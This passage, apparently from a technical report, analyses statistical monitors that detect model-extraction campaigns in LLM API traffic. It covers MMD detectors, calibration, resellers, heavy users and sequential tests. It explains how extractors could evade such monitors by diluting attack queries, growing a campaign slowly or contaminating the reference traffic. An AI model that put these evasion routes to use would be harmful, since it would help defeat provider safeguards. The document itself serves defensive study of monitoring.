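The standard window holds 1,500 queries because smaller windows missed most attacks diluted with honest traffic. An account that sends six queries a day, the rate in the alleged Moonshot relay, would take 250 days to fill one. For light users, a window therefore has to cover a very long period or pool several accounts.

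Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen pairs of attack and honest queries.

| Extraction method | Attack queries | Honest queries | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Efficient-Med | Generated medical questions | Medicine-related queries from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations | 1 |
| Model Leeching | Reading-comprehension questions in a template | The original questions | 1 |
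| MeaeQ | Text derived from Wikipedia | Posts from a hate-speech dataset, news items, two sets of film reviews | 4 |
| BERT-API | Two kinds of text derived from Wikipedia | Film reviews, sentence pairs, reading-comprehension questions, yes-or-no questions | 8 |

For each pair, they put 80% of the honest queries into the reference pool and held back the other 20% for testing. They then drew 50 honest windows and 50 attack windows, and repeated the procedure with three random seeds. The MMD detector flagged every window made up entirely of attack queries and 0.3% of the honest ones. The six older methods, adapted to the same windows, had false-positive rates from 7.3% for PRADA to 16.8% for CAP's coverage score. Mahalanobis distance did about as well as SEAT, flagging every pure attack window but also about 14% of the honest ones.

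The results for individual pairs imply that 0.3% is about six alarms in 2,100 honest windows. The eight BERT-API pairs use only four honest sources, each matched with two kinds of attack, so the six alarms may include the same window twice.

### What the 0.3% measures

In every pair, the honest test windows and the reference came from the same pool, so the detector compared film reviews with film reviews and yes-or-no questions with yes-or-no questions. A provider would get the same conditions only with a perfect domain reference, in which a customer's peers send exactly the kind of queries the customer sends. Only one of the fourteen pairs contains honest queries that people typed to a chatbot, and none contains a whole customer population.

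The 0.3% therefore doesn't measure how a specialist would fare against all customers. The same test allows an estimate, because the detector also caught 93.7% of windows in which only a tenth of the queries came from an attacker. Replacing a tenth of an honest window with attack queries moves it a tenth of the way towards the attack. If the squared MMD between attack queries and honest queries is *D*, the detector therefore usually raises an alarm at a squared MMD of 0.1² *D*, or 0.01 *D*.

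If a customer's domain makes up 1% of all traffic, his squared distance from the whole pool is 0.98 times the squared distance between his domain and the rest of the traffic. For a programmer on a service where half of the traffic is programming, the factor is 0.25. If the squared distance between the domain and the rest is similar to *D*, these customers score 98 and 25 times the level at which the detector raises an alarm fairly reliably. The real distances will differ from *D*, but they would have to be far smaller for the customer with the rare domain to avoid an alarm. An operator who uses this detector with all customers in the reference pool should expect an alarm on nearly every single-domain account.

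The main fault in that arrangement would be the threshold. Random batches from the pooled traffic differ from one another only by chance, whereas customers differ because they do different work. A provider could instead score one window from each of many honest customers and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. It would then flag about 5% of honest customers, but they would probably be the same rare specialists every week.

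Measurements on real chat traffic support the point that distance from a general reference does not identify attackers. Khilar, in the study of query monitoring described earlier, diluted a simulated campaign with natural prompts until a detector that scores how tightly a group's queries concentrate caught only half of the cases. The diluted campaign's squared MMD from the reference was about 0.035, while the most distinctive groups of ordinary users had a median of 0.145, about four times as high. The detector did not flag these groups, but a threshold on distance alone would have to flag them to catch the campaign.

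### Why a 5% threshold gave 0.3%

The threshold is set so that 5% of the benign calibration pairs exceed it, yet only 0.3% of honest windows did. Liu and colleagues call the threshold conservative but don't explain why the gap is so large. A probable cause is that the detector averages 20 comparisons for each window, while each calibration score comes from a single comparison. Averages vary less than single scores, so fewer of them exceed the threshold.

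This is an inference, but we can check it against the published figures. When two batches of equal size come from the same population, the similarity within the test window accounts for a quarter of the variance of the estimate. The similarity within the reference batch accounts for another quarter, and the similarity across the two for half. Averaging over *L* independent reference batches leaves the window's own quarter as it was and divides the rest by *L*:

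$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}[s(T)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mathrm{MMD}_u^2]} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4L}.$$

With 20 batches, the standard deviation of the averages is 54% of that of single comparisons. If the scores followed a bell curve, the 95th percentile of single comparisons would lie 1.64 of their standard deviations above zero, or 3.07 standard deviations of the averages, so about 0.1% of honest windows would exceed it. Liu and colleagues report the false-positive rate for four values of *L*.

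| Reference batches averaged | Predicted share of honest windows flagged | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The prediction is rough, because real MMD scores have a longer upper tail than a bell curve and the reference batches come from one finite pool. But it reproduces the nominal 5% for a single batch and the steep drop from one batch to five. The higher rate at ten batches is probably chance, because rates this low depend on a few windows.

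So a provider cannot infer its false-positive rate from the percentile in the design. An engineer who cut the number of reference batches from 20 to one to save time would get about eighteen times as many false alarms at the same threshold. Part of the detector's advantage over the older methods comes from the averaging. With one batch, its false-positive rate is 5.3%, not far below PRADA's 7.3%, although it still detects attacks much better.

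### When the reference contains attack queries

Some of the past traffic that a provider presumes is benign may have come from unnoticed extraction campaigns. Liu and colleagues added attack queries to the reference pool, recomputed the threshold and tested the detector with one random seed.

| Attack share of the reference | Honest windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% attack queries flagged |
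|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When 5% of the reference queries were attack queries, the detector flagged most honest windows but almost none of the windows that contained the same share of attack queries. At 10%, it flagged nearly all honest windows. It flagged every window of pure attack traffic in all four cases.

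A short formula accounts for the whole table. Let the reference contain a share *c* of attack queries and the window a share ρ. Both are mixtures of the same two sources, so the squared MMD between them is

$$(\rho - c)^2 D .$$

The alarm rate depends only on the size of the gap between the shares, whether the extra attack queries are in the window or in the reference. Four cells of the table have a gap of five percentage points, and their alarm rates lie between 57% and 63%. The two cells with a gap of ten points have rates of 90% and 94%.

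The formula also applies to two honest sources, and it shows how long a product launch would cause alarms. Suppose the medical coding firm opens a contract-review service that immediately makes up half of its traffic, and the monitor compares each week with the firm's previous four weeks. The gap is 50 percentage points in the first week, 37.5 in the second, 25 in the third and 12.5 in the fourth. By the fifth week, all four reference weeks contain the new mixture, so the gap is zero. If contracts differ from clinical notes about as much as attack queries differed from honest ones, the firm would face alarms for a month. Comparing with fewer past weeks would shorten that period, but an attacker's new behaviour would also start to look normal sooner.

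Reference traffic from a narrow domain is easier to contaminate. In a domain with 100,000 honest queries a week, about 5,300 attack queries make up 5% of the total, but the same number would be a negligible share of a whole service's traffic. An undetected attacker could therefore change what the monitor treats as normal for that domain, causing honest firms in it to trigger alarms.

### Thresholds that age

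Honest traffic changes even when no attacker has tampered with the reference. Khilar measured this on WildChat conversations, treating each anonymised IP address as an account and each week as one test. Thresholds set once on early weeks fired on 12% of later benign weeks, against a nominal rate of 1%. The later weeks contained more extreme individual users than any of the calibration weeks, and overall traffic had drifted away from the fixed reference. The MMD formula suggests that even a modest drift can cause false alarms. If programming rose from 30% to 35% of all queries, more than half of 1,500-query windows could trigger alarms.

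Updating the thresholds reduces false alarms, but not always to the intended rate. In an early experiment with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, Khilar monitored windows of 100 accounts. Fixed thresholds gave false alarms in 18.8% of benign windows. Thresholds from recent weeks lowered the rate to 5.0%, and also updating the reference lowered it to 3.4%. Detection of one narrow campaign improved from 78% to 94%. The procedure failed in windows of 500 accounts, where the corresponding false-alarm rates were 56.2%, 24.7% and 28.7%.

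How a provider samples its past traffic also affects the false-alarm rate. The textbook method builds artificial benign weeks by drawing accounts at random from the whole history. Suppose a homework deadline sends 300 students to the same problems in one week of May. Random drawing scatters these students over many artificial weeks, so none of those weeks contains the full cluster. The threshold is then too low, and the next deadline triggers an alarm. In a simulation with clusters and trends among honest users, drawing accounts independently gave false-alarm rates of 31% for one test and 100% for another. Resampling whole periods gave a rate of 0.6% for the full set of tests.

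Khilar therefore keeps each past week intact. The monitor scores each past week against the four weeks before it, as it will later do for the current week. It takes 40 benign samples from each week and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores from the eight preceding weeks, or from all earlier weeks. The threshold then reflects deadlines, fashions and bulk users as they occurred together.

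Even this did not calibrate every detector. In whole weekly populations, Khilar's version of the MMD test had a false-alarm rate of 11.6%, against a nominal 1%. Population sizes vary from week to week, and most detectors' scores change with both size and drift. One detector compares two measures of concentration within the same group, which cancels much of this change, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 0.7%. On later data not used in the design, the three main detectors had false-alarm rates between 1.8% and 1.9%, and Khilar advises providers to plan for about twice the nominal rate.

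### A frozen reference beside the rolling one

A reference that adapts to honest drift in a customer's traffic also adapts to an extraction campaign that grows slowly. Khilar simulated a campaign that grew over the eight calibration weeks. The monitor caught it in 12% of cases at full volume, compared with 95% when the same campaign started abruptly. A longer history offers little protection, because contaminated windows can determine a 99th-percentile threshold once they make up more than 1% of the history.

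For this reason, Khilar recommends keeping a frozen reference and a frozen set of calibration scores beside the rolling ones, and checking how far the thresholds move. In the simulation, a reference frozen before the campaign began raised detection from 12% to 44%, but the false-alarm rate was 5.2%. The frozen copy is too error-prone to replace the rolling one because every legitimate change after the freeze makes the customer look more suspicious.

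Software also can't simply watch for a growing difference between the frozen and rolling comparisons. Khilar's test of that kind detected slow campaigns only 3% of the time. If an account scores high against the frozen reference and low against the rolling one, the market may have changed legitimately, or an attacker may have shifted the traffic gradually. A reviewer has to find out which queries account for the difference. The frozen reference also needs updating. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from trusted traffic and controlling what enters later, so a provider might add the medical coding firm's contract-review queries only after confirming that the product exists.

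## Accounts that mix several domains or many users

A provider can compare a medical coding firm with other medical coding firms, but many honest accounts have no obvious peers because they do several kinds of work at once. An advertising agency may run chatbots for a bank, an airline and a garden centre from one account. A university may route the queries of 20,000 students and staff through a gateway, a server that forwards them all under the university's account. A company that sells note-taking software may send every user's requests with the same API key, the secret code the provider uses to identify which account to bill. A licensed reseller buys access with the provider's permission and sells it to customers who have no direct contact with the provider.

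Mixed-domain users are legitimate accounts whose queries span several subjects or come from several end users. Their combined queries usually resemble those of the whole customer population more closely than each client's queries would alone. Mixing can also hide an extractor who is one of an account's many clients.

### How far mixing dilutes a distinctive source

Suppose that a share *a* of an account's queries comes from one distinctive source *S*, and that the rest are a fair sample of the population *P*. The account is then a mixture of *S* and *P* in which *S* has the share *a*, and the population is the same mixture with a share of zero. By the earlier formula for two such mixtures, the squared MMD between them is

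$$(a - 0)^2 D_S = a^2 D_S ,$$

where $D_S$ is the squared MMD between the source alone and the population. The distance falls with the square of the share, so halving the share leaves only a quarter of the squared distance.

| Share of queries from the source | Account's squared MMD from the population |
|---|---|
| 100% | $D_S$ |
| 30% | 0.09 $D_S$ |
| 10% | 0.01 $D_S$ |
| 5% | 0.0025 $D_S$ |

To flag an account when a tenth of its traffic is extraction, a provider has to set the threshold below 0.01 $D_S$. That threshold also flags a legitimate software platform that gets a tenth of its traffic from a chain of dental clinics, if the dental traffic is as far from the population's traffic as the extraction traffic is.

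For a subject that is already common on the service, the same formula uses only the account's excess share. If programming makes up 40% of a platform's traffic and 30% of the service's, and the platform's other subjects keep their usual proportions, its squared distance from the service's overall traffic is also 0.01 times the squared distance between programming and everything else. Few businesses match a provider's overall mix of subjects to within ten percentage points, so a threshold this low would flag a large share of honest mixed accounts.

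### Honest accounts with no ordinary remainder

The a² rule assumes that the rest of the account's traffic resembles the population. An agency has no such remainder, because all its traffic comes from particular clients. If the clients are a random selection from the provider's market, their differences from the population are unrelated and partly cancel. With client *i* supplying a share $a_i$ of the queries and lying at a squared distance $D_i$, the agency's squared distance is on average

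$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i^2 D_i .$$

An agency with ten equally large clients, all at the same squared distance *D*, therefore scores 0.1 *D*. A general-purpose account scores 0.01 *D* if a tenth of its queries come from an equally distant attack, and the agency would need about a hundred equal clients to score that low. If one client supplies half the agency's traffic, that client alone contributes 0.25 *D*, however many small clients make up the rest.

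Adding users doesn't reduce an account's distance from the population if they all differ from it in the same way. If coursework makes up 35% of a university's queries and 15% of everyone else's, the squared distance between the university's traffic and everyone else's is 0.04 times the squared distance between coursework and other traffic, whether the university has 500 students or 50,000. A software platform has a similar problem if it puts the same instructions in front of every user's text and the monitor embeds both together.

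Comparing the account with its own past removes these persistent differences. However, a new client that brings a tenth of an agency's traffic shifts the account's traffic as much as an extractor would if it sent the same number of queries and was equally different from the existing clients.

### Detection in mixed windows

Liu and colleagues tested their MMD detector on windows of 1,500 queries that mixed attack queries with honest ones. The honest queries came from the same source as the reference, as the a² rule assumes.

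| Attack share of the window | Average share of windows flagged | Lowest of the 14 pairs | Highest of the 14 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% | 4.0% | 100% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 51.3% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The detector has no information about an account's purpose, so these detection rates also indicate how often it would flag an honest account with the same excess in an equally distant specialist field. If one such client made up 10% of a platform's traffic, the platform could expect an alarm on most of its windows.

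The wide range at 5% reflects how much each attack's queries differed from the honest ones. Wikipedia text was hard to detect among reading-comprehension questions because their content is similar. Extraction queries that put reading-comprehension questions into a template triggered an alarm in every window, even though the honest queries were untemplated questions from the same collection. A fixed template can therefore make even a small client easy to detect.

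Mixing affects some other detectors less predictably. On one pair of film reviews and Wikipedia text, the adapted version of PRADA flagged 68.7% of windows with a 25% attack share, none with a 50% share and all of those made up entirely of attack queries. It flags both unusually high and unusually low scores, so a mixture of the two kinds of query can score in the normal range between them. Presumably, two honest clients who pass separately could also trigger an alarm when their queries are mixed. A provider that uses such a detector has to test it on mixed accounts, because results for the separate domains don't predict how it will behave.

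### Why short windows miss small shares

Liu and colleagues also varied the window size on five of the pairs. At 100 queries per window, the detector caught 1.2% of windows with a 5% attack share and 4.8% of those with a 10% share. At 1,500 queries, it caught 74.4% and 93.6%. The false-positive rate stayed between 0% and 1.2% of windows.

The a² rule explains most of this. Random variation in the squared MMD between honest batches is inversely proportional to batch size, so the threshold for 100 queries should be about 15 times as high as for 1,500. The score grows with the square of the attack's share, so the share must be √15, or about 3.9, times as large to reach the higher threshold. A 5% share in the long window corresponds to about 19% in the short one. The reported results fit this estimate, since the detector missed nearly all 10% shares in the short windows but caught nearly all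 25% shares.

A provider can also lower the threshold. Moving it from the 95th to the 90th percentile of benign comparisons raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 0% to 1.6%. Both a longer window and a lower threshold also detect smaller differences in legitimate traffic, so agencies and platforms would probably be wrongly flagged more often than these false-positive rates suggest.

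### Judging a crowd as one user

Shared internet addresses present a similar problem, which has been measured. Many internet service providers put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one address, often without the subscribers' knowledge. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed compared shared addresses with others in the traffic of Cloudflare, a network security company. Bots accounted for an average of 7% of requests from shared addresses and 13.1% from other addresses. Yet website operators using Cloudflare rate-limited shared addresses three times as often. Slides from the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025) report that shared addresses send proportionally 16 times as many requests, so a limit that suits one household is too low for a large group sharing an address.

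Giotsas and Fayed propose identifying shared addresses and treating them differently. Their classifier relies more on the diversity of an address's traffic, including the variety of devices and connections behind it, than on its volume. A model provider often can't see this variety because a software platform's requests all come from the platform's own servers, so the provider needs another way to tell the platform's users apart.

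### Splitting the account into parts

The usual remedy is to split a mixed account and judge each part separately. Suppose a platform sends 30,000 queries a week, and one of its users sends 1,500 of them to copy a skill. That user's share is 5%, so the platform's traffic lies at 0.0025 $D_S$, while the user's own traffic lies at the full $D_S$, 400 times as far. The smaller batch needs a threshold about 20 times as high, so the net gain is a factor of 20. In general, the gain is 1/*a*, where *a* is the extractor's share of the account's queries, so splitting helps most when the extractor is a small part of a large account.

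The most direct way to split an account is by end user, if the customer cooperates. OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that developers send a safety identifier with each request. This is a stable code for one end user, made by scrambling an email address or internal user ID to hide the person's identity. OpenAI says developers can send a session code instead for visitors who haven't logged in. Companies that forward requests to several providers can pass these codes on, as Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

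User identifiers can determine who loses access after an alarm. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company may temporarily cut off an entire organisation if it sends no identifiers, but may cut off only the affected user if it does. These rules cover suspected cyber misuse, not extraction, but an extraction alarm would raise the same choice between cutting off one user and cutting off all of them. In a forum thread, *API Policy Violation Warning*, a developer with thousands of public users describes receiving a policy warning for the whole API account and fearing the loss of custom models. Another participant suggests labelling requests by user.

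Identifiers are imperfect evidence because the customer assigns them. A dishonest reseller can give one extractor many codes, and a careless developer can give all users the same one. Identifiers also shift the harm of a false positive from the whole platform to individual users. Under its biology safeguards, OpenAI blocks an identifier completely after what it considers a high-confidence violation, and says it currently can't unblock individual identifiers, so a wrongly flagged user would stay blocked.

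The provider can also split an account by system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer's software sends ahead of each user's text. An agency usually writes different instructions for a bank's chatbot than for an airline's, so the provider can group requests by matching this text, without the agency's help. This works less well if the instructions contain each user's name or the date, and it leaves all users of a single product in one group.

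Without identifiers or distinct instructions to separate users, the monitor can group queries by topic, using the distances between their embeddings. But one cluster may combine an extractor's medical questions with those of fifty honest patients, while the extractor's legal questions end up in another. An extraction campaign that covers many subjects may therefore still be diluted by honest queries in each cluster.

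### What the split costs

Splitting an account also makes its honest parts stand out more. The agency with ten equal clients was 0.1 *D* from the population, but after the split each client is *D* away, like any other single-domain user. Comparing the parts with the whole population would therefore bring back the false alarms described earlier. Each part needs its own reference, such as the client's past traffic or other companies in the same business. Topic clusters are narrow by construction, so their thresholds should come from clusters that the same procedure finds in honest accounts.

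Many parts will also be too small to judge. If 3,000 people share a platform's 30,000 weekly queries equally, each sends ten a week and takes ten weeks to fill even a 100-query window. But Liu and colleagues' detector caught nearly all windows of that size when they consisted entirely of attack queries, so a small part can be enough if it contains only the extractor's queries. If the split leaves the extractor's queries mixed with other users' queries in a small window, testing that window may catch the extractor less often than the original account-level test.

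Each additional part is also another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the monitor divides an honest agency's traffic into ten clusters, tests each at a false-positive rate of 1% per cluster, and flags the account if any cluster triggers an alarm. The rate per account can then be as high as 10%. If the clusters' alarms are independent, it is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} = 9.6\% ,$$

and it is lower if they tend to occur together. An agency with 40 clusters would reach 33% under independence, so an honest customer's risk grows with the variety of its business, even before the provider repeats the tests the following week.

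The provider can hold the false-positive rate per account at 1% or less by testing each of the ten clusters at 0.1%. Setting that threshold takes thousands of honest clusters, because only one in a thousand should exceed it, and attacks must then score higher to be detected. Khilar observed a similar problem when looking for groups of accounts. A detector that took the highest score among up to 20 groups caught none of the campaigns in which half the queries were natural prompts, while one that scored a single group caught 57%.

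If a platform has 3,000 end users, testing each one weekly with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 30 honest users a week. A rule that flags the platform whenever any user is flagged would therefore flag it almost every week. The provider should treat each flag as evidence about that user, and judge the platform by whether it has more flags than similar platforms.

### Resellers, honest and otherwise

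A mixture of requests from unrelated customers doesn't prove that a reseller's traffic is free of extraction. The network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which Anthropic says made detection harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A licensed reseller could produce the same mixture.

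If one of a licensed reseller's 2,000 customers is extracting the model, an alarm on the reseller's account is correct about the traffic but wrong about the reseller and the other 1,999 customers. If the provider counts the alarm as a true positive because the account contains an attack, its per-account false-positive rate omits the harm to those customers. Counting by end user would include that harm, but only if the reseller passes on reliable identifiers.

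An honest company's account can also become mixed without the company knowing. Anthropic reports that proxy services often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so a medical coding firm's queries may share an account with a stranger's programming tasks. The provider could separate the two by system prompt, then replace the key without closing the firm's account.

For a reseller, the more useful evidence is outside the query text. The provider can check the reseller's licence and payment records, ask how it verifies its own customers, and see whether it stops a user whom the provider has identified. A reseller that passes these checks could still store the answers and sell them later. Khilar suggests that an account relaying many users' interleaved sessions might be less coherent from one session to the next than an ordinary user's account, but does not test this. A licensed reseller's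 account also interleaves users' sessions, so a monitor using this signal would need to compare it with other licensed resellers' accounts.

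## Heavy users and repeated testing

Resellers and software platforms often send far more queries than the typical account. So does a medical coding firm that processes every note from a chain of hospitals. These users are legitimate, but their volume alone can trigger an alarm. Even a monitor that ignores volume may flag them more often than small customers, because it tests them more often or on larger samples.

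### Limits on volume

Request volume differs enormously between customers. In 48 hours of traffic on one production language-model service, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests, according to *ServeGen* (2025). If a limit flagged the busiest 1% of these clients, the provider would have to investigate 24 clients that together sent at least 74% of all requests.

*A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which most users send few requests to a few models, while a small number send very many requests to a much wider range. The study suggests that these heavy users may be automated applications, proxy services, model routers or agents. Some extractors also use proxy services, so a volume limit would catch a few of them along with many legitimate customers. It would miss the alleged Moonshot relay, whose accounts averaged about 56 exchanges each in ten days.

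Khilar tested a detector that measures the busiest accounts' share of weekly traffic and found a false-alarm rate of 14.2%, against a nominal 1%. Looking for sudden growth would probably not help either. The largest clients in *ServeGen* had stable request and answer lengths but fluctuating request rates, so a growth alarm would react to the part of honest heavy users' traffic that varies most.

### How false alarms add up

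The false-positive rate of 0.3% that Liu and colleagues report applies to one window of 1,500 queries. Each further window is another chance of a false alarm, like each further cluster of a split account. For *k* independent windows, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^k .$$

| Queries a month | Windows a month | Expected false alarms a month | Chance of at least one in a month | Chance of at least one in a year |
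|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.7 | 0.02 | 2% | 21% |
| 100,000 | 67 | 0.2 | 18% | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 667 | 2 | 86% | almost 100% |

The largest customer is more than forty times as likely as the smallest to be flagged in a given month, even though both are honest and the detector applies the same test to every window. To hold the largest customer's monthly risk at 1%, the provider would need a false-positive rate of about one in 66,000 windows. Setting a threshold for that rate directly from data would take hundreds of thousands of honest windows.

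The provider could instead count alarms. A customer with a million queries a month would average two false alarms. If the windows were independent, seven or more would occur in only about 0.5% of months. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence on this account, but would be more surprising on an account with one window a month.

Windows from one customer are rarely independent, because the customer does much the same work every day. Suppose that 99% of customers have a false-positive rate of 0.1% per window, and the other 1%, who work in rare specialisms, have a rate of 20%. If every customer sends 10,000 queries in a month, the average rate is still 0.3%, but about 0.7% of the ordinary customers would face a false alarm that month, compared with 77% of the specialists. Overall, 1.4% of customers would face one, fewer than the 2% in the table.

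This dependence leaves the number of false alarms unchanged but concentrates them on fewer customers. In the extreme case, where either all of a customer's windows trigger alarms or none do, 0.3% of customers would be flagged however much they sent, and they would be flagged in every window. The table therefore overstates how many heavy users would ever be flagged, and those who are would be flagged more often than it implies.

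False alarms can also cluster in time. In the later data that Khilar held out for a final test, they occurred in only two or three of 17 weeks. A school holiday or a new trend in prompts can change many customers' traffic at once, so a provider may see no false alarms for months and then have to review a large batch of honest accounts.

### Small differences in large samples

A provider could avoid hundreds of tests by judging a heavy user's whole month as one window. But a larger window reveals smaller differences. By the same scaling that made short windows miss small shares, the smallest share that the detector can reliably find shrinks as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of queries. Starting from the 10% that 1,500 queries usually reveal gives these estimates:

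| Queries in the window | Smallest share reliably detected |
|---|---|
| 1,500 | 10% |
| 15,000 | 3.2% |
| 150,000 | 1% |
| 1,500,000 | 0.3% |

No honest customer's queries match the population's to within 1%. Suppose programming makes up 30% of a service's traffic and 31% of the queries from a customer's general-purpose assistant, with all other subjects in their usual proportions. If programming is as far from the other subjects as attack queries were from honest ones, a window of 150,000 queries from the assistant would probably trigger an alarm. A real assistant would also differ in its users' countries, ages and habits, and in its developer's instructions.

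The 0.3% false-positive rate doesn't apply here, because it was measured on honest windows drawn from the same pool as the reference. A real customer's queries differ slightly from the reference. A window of 1,500 queries is often too small to detect that difference, but as the window grows, the false-positive rate for that customer approaches 100%.

### Requiring a minimum difference

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. With enough data, even a trivial difference is significant, so a threshold for heavy users should also require the difference to be large enough to matter.

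One way to do this is to choose a tolerated squared distance δ and raise an alarm only when the customer's distance is clearly above it. If $\hat d$ is the estimated squared distance and SE its standard error, the typical size of its random error, the rule for a single test at about 1% is

$$\hat d - 2.33\,\mathrm{SE}(\hat d) > \delta .$$

More data reduces the standard error but does not bias $\hat d$ upwards. A customer whose true distance is below δ therefore becomes less likely to trigger an alarm as he sends more queries. The MMD detector's estimate suits this rule because it equals the true squared distance on average, so a provider can average the scores from many ordinary windows. The provider should calculate the standard error from the variation between weeks, since windows from the same week tend to be similar.

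The provider can set δ from the distances of known honest customers in the same business, for example at the level that 99% of them stay below. Suppose a medical coding firm's squared distance from its peers is 0.002, with a standard error of 0.0001. The distance is twenty times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. But if honest coding firms commonly reach 0.01, the firm is ordinary and the monitor shouldn't flag it.

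The rule can miss more extraction queries in larger accounts. If δ corresponds to a 10% share of attack queries, an account that sends a million queries a month could include almost 100,000 extraction queries without triggering an alarm, nearly ten times the largest budget in Khilar's student-model test. Lowering δ would bring back the false alarms on honest customers, so splitting a mixed account into parts helps more.

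### A suspicion score that grows with the session

Some detectors treat continued use as evidence in itself. The honeypot in *Let Them Steal* adds up four components for each query. With its default settings, the score of query *t* in a session is

$$s_t = 0.20 + 0.15\,L_t + 0.15\,K_t + \min\left(0.35,\ 0.7\,\frac{t}{500}\right).$$

$L_t$ is 1 if the query has at least eight tokens (the words or word fragments a model reads) and 0 otherwise. $K_t$ is 1 if the query contains a term such as "define", "explain" or "which". The last component rises in proportion to the number of queries until it reaches its cap of 0.35 at the 250th, so a session of 500 queries also adds 0.35. Once the score exceeds 0.60, the system's answers start to include phrases that point towards the honeypot.

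Dai and Dong, who designed the honeypot, simulated 500 honest medical sessions of 50 queries each. At a threshold of 0.4, 4.2% of the sessions triggered the defence. The rate was 1.3% at 0.5 and zero at 0.6. They also simulated four kinds of heavy user:

| Simulated user | Queries per session | 95th percentile of the score | False triggers at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student asking for definitions and explanations | 50 | 0.52 | 0% |
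| Researcher with long technical queries | 50 | 0.53 | 0% |
| Technical support, sustained troubleshooting | 80 | 0.55 | 0% |
| Exam preparation, rapid questions about definitions | 100 | 0.57 | 0% |

The 500 simulated sessions produced no false positives because they were short, and no query can score above 0.57 within the first 50. A long query with a keyword can pass the 0.60 threshold from about the 72nd query, and any query of at least eight tokens passes it from about the 179th. If a medical coding firm sent its notes in one continuous session, almost every note after that point would trigger the defence, and the phrases the defence adds could break software that expects only billing codes.

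The exam-preparation result depends on how the simulated questions were worded. Under the published formula, the defence would have been triggered if one of the last 29 questions had contained both a keyword and eight tokens. The reported scores also don't quite fit the formula, because its components add up to at most 0.85 and the attacker's reported mean is 0.86.

*Let Them Steal* suggests accumulating suspicion across an account's sessions, because the score otherwise resets each session, but warns that this would need careful calibration to protect honest users. With the present settings, every account would reach the cap after 250 queries and stay there, so the score would work much like a volume limit of about 179 queries.

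### Tests that bound the chance of any false alarm

A monitor with a fixed weekly false-positive rate will eventually flag almost every honest customer. A sequential test combines the evidence from successive weeks and can limit the chance that an honest customer ever triggers an alarm. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) traces the idea to Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test and describes a modern version, the conformal test martingale, as a betting scheme.

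The monitor first ranks this week's score among past benign scores. If *n* past scores are available and *r* of them are at least as high as the new one, the conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1} .$$

A low p-value means that the week is unusual. If honest weeks are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, every rank is equally likely. *Testing randomness* (2019) notes that the p-values are then independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. (Ties between scores need a random tie-break for this to hold exactly.)

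The monitor then bets imaginary money that p-values will be low. It starts with a capital of 1 and might multiply it each week by

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}} .$$

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged and one of 1 halves it. The average factor is 1 when p-values are evenly spread, so the bet is fair and the monitor can't expect to profit from an honest customer. In probability theory, the capital in a fair game is a martingale. Ville's inequality, which *WATCH* (2025) uses to control false alarms in deployed AI systems, limits the chance that the capital *M* ever becomes large:

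$$\Pr[M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t] \le \alpha .$$

An alarm that sounds only when the capital reaches 100 times its starting value therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding for an honest customer, however many weeks the monitor runs. Three weeks with p-values of 0.01 would raise the capital to 125 times its starting value and trigger the alarm.

### What the delay costs

Khilar compared both approaches on groups of accounts. The figures below are for the detector that compares two measures of concentration. The last column shows how much the answers collected by the time of the alarm raised a small student model's mathematics score.

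| Rule | False alarms | Typical first alarm for a dataset campaign | Student's gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% threshold every week | In a quarter of benign runs within 16 weeks | Week 1 | 8.8 points |
| Conformal test martingale | At most 1% ever, if its assumptions hold | Week 3 | 12.7 points |

Sixteen independent weekly tests, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would give at least one false alarm in about 15% of runs. A quarter of the observed runs had one. This fits the actual weekly rate on the same later data, which was 1.8 to 1.9% and implies 25 to 26%. An error of less than one percentage point in the weekly rate therefore adds about ten points over four months.

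The sequential rule took three weeks because there is a limit to how much evidence one week can add. With 320 past scores, the lowest possible p-value is 1/321, for which Khilar's betting function multiplies the capital by about 9.4. Two weeks at that p-value bring the capital to 89, just short of the required 100. With about 350 past scores, two weeks at the lowest possible p-value would have been enough.

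Less distinctive campaigns take longer. Khilar cites Wald's approximation for the average number of weeks that the best sequential test needs,

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}} ,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much a week's score tells the monitor about whether a campaign is present. Halving this quantity doubles the wait. When natural prompts made up half of each campaign, the typical first alarm on the development data came in week 15 under the sequential rule and week 3 under weekly thresholds. On the later data, neither rule typically raised an alarm within 16 weeks. Khilar did not run the sequential rule with the most robust detector in the study, so its delay is unknown.

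### Honest customers who always differ

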